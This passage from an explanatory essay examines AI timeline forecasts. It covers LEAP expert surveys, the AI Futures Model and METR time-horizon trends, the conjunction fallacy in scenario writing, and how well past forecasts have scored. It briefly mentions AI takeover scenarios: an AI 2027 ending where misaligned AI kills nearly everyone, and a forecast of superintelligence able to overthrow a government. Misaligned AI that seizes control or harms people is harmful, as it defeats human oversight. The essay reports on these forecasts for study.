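| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The panel's forecasts covered effects of AI progress that a date for AGI would not show. The panel expected rapid progress to make the world both more dangerous and healthier. The median expert also gave a 25% chance that, under rapid progress, two more of the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Yet forecasts of life satisfaction hardly differed between the scenarios.

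Conditional forecasts also separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about its consequences. If the three scenarios cover every possibility, the overall probability of a catastrophe C is

P(C) = P(C | slow) × P(slow) + P(C | moderate) × P(moderate) + P(C | rapid) × P(rapid).

A reader who disagrees with the panel about how fast AI will improve can change the scenario probabilities and keep the risk forecasts. The panel puts the risk by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If we assume, purely for illustration, 4% for moderate progress, then weights of 28% for slow, 49% for moderate and 23% for rapid give a total risk of 4.8%, almost half of it from the rapid scenario. If the experts really give rapid progress only a 6% chance, and the difference goes to moderate, the total falls to 3.8% and the rapid scenario's share to a sixth. The confusion about votes therefore has little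 effect on the total risk, but it matters a lot for whether a government should concentrate on preparing for rapid progress.

The gap between two conditional forecasts may have causes other than faster AI. If progress is often slow because of strict regulation that also makes AI safer, some of the difference between 2% and 10% comes from the regulation. The risk might then be higher than 2% in a world where a chip shortage slowed AI. For this reason, the institute wrote that its questions only partly identify the extra risk from rapid progress. The scenarios also stop at 2030, so the forecast for 2100 after slow progress includes worlds where AI speeds up later.

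These forecasts are also hard to check. If progress is rapid, nobody will learn how many people would have died of malaria in 2050 after slow progress. Only forecasts for the scenario that happens can be scored, and the panel may not agree on which scenario happened.

Using a test result as the condition avoids that last problem, because everyone can see whether an AI has reached a given score. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, if AI got particular results on tests of its ability to do AI research. But a test covers a much narrower part of the world than a scenario does.

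### The Riemann hypothesis and the panel's record

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a LEAP survey in which experts forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven famous problems in mathematics that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000, and only one had been solved when LEAP began. The survey ran from August 18 to September 15, 2025, and 277 experts took part. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040.

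An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the remaining six, followed in November 2026, about 14 months after the survey and 13 months before the first deadline. If the median expert's 10% were spread evenly between the survey and that deadline, the chance of a solution by then would have been about 5%.

Under LEAP's rules, the forecast comes true when the Clay Institute credibly reports a solution. If people found it with AI's help, most of a five-specialist panel must also agree that AI's part was original and important and that people probably couldn't have solved the problem without it. The rules don't require the Clay Institute to award its prize, which takes at least two years after publication. Many of the more sceptical experts treated that delay as a reason a solution by 2027 or even 2030 was almost impossible, so some low forecasts may reflect a misreading of the rules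 rather than a view about AI.

The details of a rule can decide whether a dramatic event counts. LEAP also asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after that survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

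Even if the Riemann proof meets every condition, it can't show that the panel is badly calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, so some of them have to happen. One proof settles the forecasts for all three dates, and all 277 experts were forecasting the same event, so this is only one test. People are also much more likely to check a forecast after a surprising event, which creates a selection effect.

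The proof is more informative about which experts to trust on this subject. A quarter of them gave a chance of 3% or less by the end of 2027, while the most optimistic tenth gave about 45% or more. Someone who had trusted a 3% forecaster and a 45% forecaster equally should now favour the second by 15 to 1 on this question. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The median expert's 10% scores 0.81, a forecast of 45% scores 0.30, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

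Experts also seem to have underestimated progress on FrontierMath. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on the easier tiers by the end of 2030, and only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier more than four years before that date.

In a spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model before the survey closed. The experts didn't expect AI to reach eight hours until 2030, but it would do so by early 2027 if the length doubles every seven months.

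Murphy and colleagues also mention a 2022 survey in which both experts and superforecasters significantly underestimated how far AI would progress by 2025.

Together, these misses are better evidence than the Riemann proof alone that such panels underestimate AI's abilities, although three of the four concern mathematics and software and so are partly the same mistake. They are a good reason to move LEAP's dates for mathematics and software earlier, but a much weaker reason to change its forecasts that AI will assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030 or that driverless cars will provide 20% of ride-hailing trips. Those outcomes also depend on employers, regulators and the cost of building cars.

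## How do timeline models treat the stages before transformative AI?

The builder of a timeline model has to write equations for what drives AI progress and choose a value for each unknown, whereas LEAP's panellists can give a date without working out how AI would reach that point. Anyone can therefore change one of the model's assumptions and see how far the date moves. Some of these models also simulate the stages before transformative AI, so they could provide scenarios of partial progress as well as dates.

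### Where published dates come from

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median forecasts were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. The second question asked when all occupations would become "fully automatable", as AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) words it. A machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job, so the dates ought to be close together. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the second date is later because full automation also requires companies to deploy the technology, but the question was about ability. Respondents seem to have imagined different things when they read about tasks and about occupations.

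A year earlier, the same two medians had been 2060 and 2164. Even under a single definition, the way a survey frames the question can move the median by 10 to 15 years. For example, respondents answer differently when asked for the probability by a given year than when asked for the year in which the probability reaches 50%.

According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of AGI was February 2033 on September 4, 2026. It was about the same at the start of the year, even though forecasters on public sites such as Metaculus can revise their numbers at any time.

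Compute-based models estimate how much computing power AGI needs and when developers will have it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the number of operations a human brain performs each second to predict human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010. He later changed the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report instead estimated the computing power needed to train something like a brain. Cotra also allowed for better algorithms by using effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If developers use four times as much computing power and their algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute rises eightfold. Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was 2050.

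A model with only one threshold can't describe much partial progress, since it treats every year before the threshold as a year with too little computing power. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model added an intermediate stage. Davidson split AI research and chip development into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Research speeds up as AI automates more tasks, so AI automates the remaining ones sooner. Davidson's settings originally gave AGI in 2040, but computing power and algorithms have improved faster than expected, and with newer data the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

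The AI Futures Project thinks brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record, because around 2000 Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg were already predicting AGI in the late 2020s. But those dates haven't arrived yet, and the first date Moravec predicted passed without human-level AI.

Other forecasters extrapolate a trend instead of using the brain as a reference point. In late 2025 the leading AI companies had annual revenue of about $20 billion, growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project gives this method only some weight because every earlier technology industry stopped growing that fast long before it approached that size.

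### Extrapolating the time horizon

The trend that has most influenced recent forecasts is the length of the tasks that AI can complete in METR's tests, which METR calls the time horizon. If the horizon is H₀ now and doubles every d months, the time it takes to reach a target H* is

t = d × log₂(H*/H₀).

Suppose, for illustration, that the horizon is 10 hours and that replacing human programmers requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year. The horizon would have to grow 200-fold, which is about 7.6 doublings. That would take about 31 months if it doubles every 4 months and 42 months if it doubles every 5.5 months.

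The choice of target can matter more than the doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland work on the same model at the AI Futures Project, but in the spring of 2026 Kokotajlo thought AI could replace a company's programmers once it completed one-year tasks 80% of the time, while Lifland thought the tasks would have to be 125 years long. Lifland thinks they disagree about how reliable the AI must be and how to measure the length of a task that many people share.

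A target 125 times as long adds seven doublings under the formula, or 31 months at Lifland's doubling time of 4.5 months. In their model, the longer target delays the date by only 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029. Most of the difference comes from the model's assumption that doublings get faster. The reasoning is that if AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite, which steady doubling never achieves. If the first doubling in the illustration took 4 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in 22 months and become infinite in 40.

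Nobody knows how strongly the trend bends. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa calculated that changing this assumption alone could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

It is also unclear how well the benchmark represents real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If a 33-fold gap stayed constant, the horizon for real work would lag by five doublings, or 20 months at the faster rate. But Naam found that the gap is growing, so the horizon for real work must also be doubling more slowly, and the lag would be longer.

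*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time-horizon chart in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found continued exponential gains in some abilities but weaker results where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Time-horizon forecasts are therefore most believable for work that a computer can check.

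### Five milestones and a feedback loop

The AI Futures Project released its AI Futures Model on December 31, 2025. It follows one leading AI company through five milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace the company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Also match the best human at choosing and interpreting experiments, so the company no longer needs human researchers |
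| Superintelligent AI researcher | Beat the best researcher by twice the margin that separates the best from the median |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Beat the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the margin that separates them from the median professional |

The main inputs are projections of the company's computing power and human workforce. From these, the model repeats the same cycle:

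1. It calculates effective compute from the computing power used in training and the current efficiency of the software.
2. It converts effective compute into coding ability. In the original version, METR's trend determined how much effective compute an automated coder needs.
3. It works out how much faster the company can write and run experiments with AI of that ability.
4. It turns the extra research into more efficient software, with diminishing returns because good ideas become harder to find.
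5. More efficient software raises effective compute, and the cycle starts again.

Once AI does all the coding, faster coding helps less and less, because the company doesn't have enough computing power to run every experiment it could write. Progress then depends more on what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions and learning from results, which lets the company get more out of each experiment.

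Whether this leads to an intelligence explosion depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Let b be the time one doubling of AI's research speed-up takes, divided by the time the previous doubling took, when only taste is improving. If b is below 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, so better taste alone can keep progress accelerating. With Lifland's estimates, b was below 1 in 38% of the simulations. The median b was 1.2, which means each doubling took 20% longer than the last.

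Kwa's rival model has 8 parameters instead of 33. It has no separate research taste, and people always remain the bottleneck on whatever AI can't do. By the same arithmetic that Sanders used for OpenAI, if AI does a fraction f of research tasks almost instantly, human researchers work faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f).

Automating 73% of the work of AI research makes that work 3.7 times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast. So AI could do nearly three quarters of the work while human labor still limited the speed, and most of the acceleration would come from automating the last quarter. Research output would rise by less than these factors, because it also depends on computing power.

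AI never reaches 100% in Kwa's model, but the median date for 99% is 2032. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows AI down or progress hits a wall. By a wall, Kwa means that growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better design for AI systems, and companies run out of useful new ways to spend money on improving them. These conditions define a plateau scenario fairly precisely. The agreement between Kwa's model and the larger one is only modest support for the larger model, because Kwa based the simpler model on it and took many of the inputs from educated guesses in other forecasts.

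### The futures that a median hides

A single run of the AI Futures Model gives one date for each milestone. Nobody knows the right values for the model's parameters, so the forecasters give each parameter a probability distribution. They then use a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each parameter, runs the model and records the dates. The forecast F(t) is the share of runs in which a milestone has arrived by date t.

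Each run is also a rough history of the future, and some of these histories stall. Here are ten invented runs:

| Run | Automated coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2028 | 2029 |
| 2 | 2028 | 2030 |
| 3 | 2029 | 2030 |
| 4 | 2030 | 2041 |
| 5 | 2031 | 2033 |
| 6 | 2033 | Never |
| 7 | 2034 | 2036 |
| 8 | 2038 | 2040 |
| 9 | 2050 | 2060 |
| 10 | Never | Never |

The median dates are 2032 for the automated coder and 2038 for superintelligence, but none of the ten runs has a gap close to six years. The gap is two years or less in six runs and at least ten years in two, and superintelligence never arrives in the other two. The medians also don't show how many runs are at each stage at a given time. At the end of 2035, four runs have superintelligence and the other six are still at some stage of partial progress, three with an automated coder and three without.

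The real model produces the same kinds of run. With Lifland's December 2025 estimates, AI went from automated coder to superintelligence within a year in 26% of runs and within three years in 43%. In some of the remaining runs, the intelligence explosion stalled and AI needed much more computing power to advance further. Lifland thought the model was too slow for this transition and raised the figures to 30% and 60%. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085.

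A planner could group the stalled runs into scenarios. In one group, software would be cheap and plentiful but people would still decide what to research. In another, AI would do all AI research without becoming superintelligent. The AI Futures Project's detailed test for top-expert-dominating AI allows for AI that is capable but scarce. The AI must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, but it only has to do any 10% of them at once, using half of the country's AI computing power. If computing needs rise in proportion, all of that computing power would cover 20% of remote jobs.

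However, these scenarios would be about AI research. The AI Futures Project estimates general abilities only very roughly, and its milestones don't specify who can afford AI, whether hospitals trust it, or whether robots can do physical work.

### Why the dates moved in 2026

The model first forecast later dates than the model the group had published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. With Lifland's estimates, the date for a superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone than the automated coder, was three to five years later. Most of the difference came from changes to the equations rather than new evidence. The old model hadn't properly accounted for diminishing returns or the computing power that experiments need, and a bug had exaggerated how much early AI speeds up research.

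Forecasts then moved earlier again in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5, because METR had revised its measurements and new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By the simple formula, that cut alone moves his date about six months earlier.

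In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate how capable an automated coder must be, because its forecasters couldn't settle what time horizon it needs. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. If uplift is u₀ now and an automated coder corresponds to u*, then

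t = d × log₂((u* − 1)/(u₀ − 1)).

Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the target at 20, which means reaching the target would take 21 months, until about May 2028. But current uplift is very uncertain. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 on average, which would shorten the time to 13 months. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would lengthen it to 44 months.

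One reader questioned whether uplift is the right measure, since making programmers much faster doesn't show that AI could work without them. The team replied that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift is a fair sign of how close it is to doing everything. The team may be right, but the objection describes a plausible form of partial progress, in which programmers become 30 times as productive and companies still need them. Other readers doubted the revenue method because companies can sell more AI without making it much more capable.

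The time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because each method sets the same quantity in the same model and the same people chose the inputs. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

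The largest revision came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had previously given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. After the revision, everyone in the group expected one in 2027.

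That is a big change to base on one uncertain estimate. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3. Raising its central figure of 2 to the power of 0.8 reproduces the 1.7, and doing the same to the ends of the range gives 1.2 and 2.4. Outsiders can't narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A small experiment gives some public evidence that AI's help with research is growing. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from the change of model. But this was a pilot with a single task, and a program's running time is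 easy to measure, so the result doesn't show that AI has become equally helpful in deciding what to research.

### What the models leave out

Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They exclude regulation, deliberate slowdowns and war. Before that, the forecasters hadn't settled whether their dates allowed for government intervention, and some had assumed the dates didn't. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, by contrast, assigned separate probabilities to regulation and war. Anyone using the AI Futures Project's forecasts to predict when AI will actually arrive has to allow for these possibilities, which can only make the date later.

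Slow adoption is missing too, because the milestones concern what AI can do and not how widely people use it.

Some omissions make the forecasts too late. The model doesn't include AI that improves chip design, builds chip factories or enlarges the economy that pays for them. Forecasters use their judgement to adjust for such gaps. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035. Halstead thought these figures were overconfident and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

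### The spread of views in late 2026

In November 2026 several well-known forecasters gave new dates. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he no longer thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, as he had earlier in the year. Two weeks later, Patel brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reported Christiano's view in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The table compares their forecasts with those of Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel.

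| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace all human AI researchers, if nobody slows it down | Probably 2027 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows it down | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
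| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Metaculus | AGI | Median of February 2033 (in September) |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| LEAP experts | AGI at no more than five times human cost | Median of 2050, if it arrives this century |

The forecasts differ partly because they predict different events. Replacing the researchers at one company is much easier than automating all work. Some of the early forecasts also assume that nobody slows AI down. A few forecasts don't define the event. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), pointed out that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicted "AGI 2027" without a definition, so it is unclear how to judge whether the prediction was right.

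Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about the same event mainly because they differ on the software-only singularity, the idea that AI could keep making AI research more efficient, by many factors of ten, without more computing power or real-world data. Erdil doesn't think current evidence justifies much confidence in it and puts the chance at 10 to 20% over the next three years. In the AI Futures Model, whether such a singularity happens is close to the question of whether b is below 1.

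Patel's argument depends on whether AI research resembles mathematics. In 2023 AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 it had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord has objected that AI still shows little sign of generating deep new questions. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want changes that measurably improve a model, and AI can keep trying huge numbers of them. But large experiments are expensive, so a company still needs good judgement to decide which ones to run, and METR found that AI lagged in judgement.

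In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities that most jobs need. On this view, AI could automate its own development first, and the resulting AI could then automate most other work.

Erdil gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2040. If such an explosion would lead to full automation by 2040, it accounts for 20 of those 50 percentage points. The other 30 must come from the 80% of futures without an early explosion, so the chance of full automation by 2040 in those futures is 30/80, or 37.5%. Erdil's forecasts therefore imply a median later than 2040 if 2029 begins without an explosion.

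## Do detailed stories make a future seem likelier than it is?

A run of a timeline model produces a list of dates, whereas *AI 2027*, which some of the same forecasters wrote, tells a full story. In it, China steals an AI from the leading American company, an employee leaks a safety memo to the New York Times, and a small committee votes on whether to slow down. Each detail makes the future easier to picture but makes the whole story less likely to come true.

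For any event A and any added detail B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Adding a detail to a story lowers its probability unless that detail is certain to accompany the rest. A story with twenty details, each 90% likely given the ones before it, has a 12% chance of being right throughout. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast makes this effect easy to see because it gives probabilities that readers can multiply. When people read a story instead, they tend to think the added details make it likelier.

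### How people judge a story's probability

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether added detail makes a forecast seem likelier. They questioned 115 people, mostly analysts who forecast for a living, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion, although the second can't be more likely than the first.

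No analyst saw both versions, so nobody directly contradicted themselves. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the suspension that the first group may not have thought of. The experiment shows that the two averages are inconsistent, but not which one was wrong, because a detail can either mislead people or remind them of a real danger they had overlooked.

People also make the mistake when they see both options. In the same paper, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, and it becomes less common when people count cases. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave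 the second group the higher figure. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group.

Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. If s(A) is the strength of the evidence that a description of A brings to mind, the judged probability of A rather than B is

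s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

People usually judge an event more likely when the cases that make it up are listed, even though the event hasn't changed. Stanford students put the chance that a random death was from natural causes at 58% on average. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. When natural causes were split into seven categories, the total was 127%.

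Lists of this kind can push an AI forecast in either direction. Suppose the evidence a reader has in mind for transformative AI by 2035 has a weight of 1 and the evidence against it has a weight of 3, which gives a judged probability of 25%. If a list of routes raises the weight for it to 1.5, the probability rises to 33%. If a list of obstacles instead raises the weight against it to 4.5, the probability falls to 18%. Convergence Analysis listed seven routes to transformative AI, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten things that all had to go right, and either list could change a reader's estimate even if the reader learned nothing new from it.

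Odd details can make a future seem less likely. In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that listing unusual cases of an event can lower people's estimates of its probability. That may help explain why some readers dismissed *AI 2027*. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) told Kokotajlo that parts of the scenario had felt like science fiction.

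The number of cases on a form matters too. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argued that people start by dividing the probability equally among the listed cases, then adjust too little for what they know. They found the effect in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading decision analysts showed it. A simple version is

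reported probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × belief,

where n is the number of cases and w is the pull towards equal shares. Take a forecaster who believes transformative AI has a 10% chance, with w at 0.3. If the only options are "transformative" and "not transformative", the forecaster reports 22%. If the form splits the second option into four kinds of partial progress, the answer drops to 13%. LEAP's question had three scenarios, so the same pull would turn a belief of about 19% into the 23% that experts reported for rapid progress.

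People give too little probability to possibilities that aren't listed separately. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. With the full diagram, people attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major causes, that category should have grown to about 47%, but people gave it only 14%. Adding an "anything else" scenario makes a set cover every possibility, but forecasters will probably still underestimate that scenario.

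Philip Tetlock studied scenarios as part of the long-running project behind *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), in which 284 experts made political and economic forecasts. In experiments on the futures of Canada and Japan, experts estimated the chances of several outcomes, such as Quebec leaving Canada. Some of them first worked through detailed stories of how each outcome could come about. The stories made the outcomes seem likelier, even when the outcomes were mutually exclusive, so the probabilities added up to well over 100%. The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and could see how almost any of the stories might happen. Foxes were otherwise the better forecasters.

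The exercise also made forecasts less accurate, but anything that drew attention to dramatic change would have done so, because Canada stayed together. In a period of rapid change, the same exercise might have improved accuracy. The totals above 100% are the stronger evidence because they are wrong whatever happens.

### Writing one period at a time

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, for a workshop on short stories about the future of AI. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote each year through 2026 as if the earlier ones had happened as he described.

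Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* (2025) in the same way. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on to an ending, then threw the whole draft away and started again. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, they also drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises in which people played companies and governments. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

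Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't produce a typical future. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026, Lifland gave the example of a very strange event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. The most likely version of any month doesn't include it, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%, so a story without any would be too normal. Lifland thought the AI 2027 team should probably have included more of them, although critics could then have attacked each one as far-fetched.

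For other details, the team had to choose something even when every option was unlikely. They gave the story's AI the goals they considered most likely, but Lifland recalled giving those goals only about a 10 or 20% chance. If the year had a 20% chance of being right and the AI's goals had an independent 15% chance, the chance of both being right would be 3%.

But that isn't a good argument against the broader claim that AI could become superhuman within a few years. The claim would be true if any of thousands of different stories happened, and *AI 2027* is only one of them.

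### Why the story happens in 2027

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began the first draft in early 2024. By publication it had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland told AXRP that everyone on the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to it. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so they kept it in 2027.

The medians were later than the most likely year because the forecasts had a long tail of late dates. A story has to be set in some year, and the most likely one is a reasonable choice, but the title gave that year without the rest of the distribution.

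Many readers took AI 2027 as a point forecast. AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied it was confident about 2027, and in November 2025 it added a note to the story's front page saying it wasn't. Lifland thought the name was partly to blame, and said readers had focused on the date more than the team expected.

The team had tried to avoid seeming too certain by writing two endings. In one, the companies keep racing and misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down and keeps control. Both endings follow the same story up to late 2027, so they show uncertainty about the outcome but not the date. The AI Futures Project's own tabletop exercise starts in April 2027 of the story because that is the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction" to the team, yet the story is just as detailed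 after that point.

### The 2021 story's record

Spicer's *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scored 35 claims about 2022 to 2024. In total, it rated 19 correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct, and 7 wrong. The share rated fully correct fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before. Spicer spent only about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition.

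In 2026, Kokotajlo himself went through the story with Collier, including its last two years. The table combines some of their verdicts with Spicer's and with later events.

| Claim in the 2021 story | Result |
|---|---|
| By 2023, AI revenue can repay training costs of over $100 million within about a year | Correct |
| The largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | About right |
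| The US and China fight over chip restrictions in 2024 | Happened, but in 2022 |
| New factories start to end the chip shortage in 2024 | Wrong |
| AI agents arrive in 2025, after training on games such as Diplomacy | Right about agents, wrong about games |
| AI propaganda surges, and the internet splits into ideological camps | Mostly wrong |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots in 2026 | Too low |
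| No self-driving cars by 2026 | Wrong where Waymo operates |

Some of these results are impressive, especially for a story that Kokotajlo wrote alone. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, noticed that Kokotajlo was mostly right about technology and mostly wrong about politics and culture, and Spicer had the same impression. Kokotajlo could extrapolate trends in computing power and revenue, but he could not have predicted from any comparable trend that Elon Musk would buy Twitter. The chip factories are an exception because they are technology too, but the obstacle there was construction time.

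### AI 2027's record so far

In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the story. By August, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised this to between 70 and 90%. The table includes some of their results and three later ones. The last row comes from the model behind the story, not the story itself.

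| Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading AI company earns $18 billion a year | End of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | Late 2025 | 0 to 2 months among US companies |
| China merges its AI projects and concentrates its computing power | Mid-2026 | Hasn't happened |
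| AI finds serious software flaws by itself, on a large scale | Early 2027 | April 2026 |
| Leading AI company worth $2.5 trillion | 2026 | About $2.2 trillion in December |
| AI completes three-week coding tasks 80% of the time | End of 2026 | Probably far behind |

The $2.2 trillion figure is Anthropic's first-day value of $1.75 trillion, scaled up for the later rise in its share price. The shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, and Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026) reported that they were about 45% above it by December 4.

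The coding result is a rough projection. METR measured a time horizon of 3.1 hours at 80% success in the spring. Two more doublings by December would bring that to about 12 hours, a tenth of the 120 hours in three working weeks.

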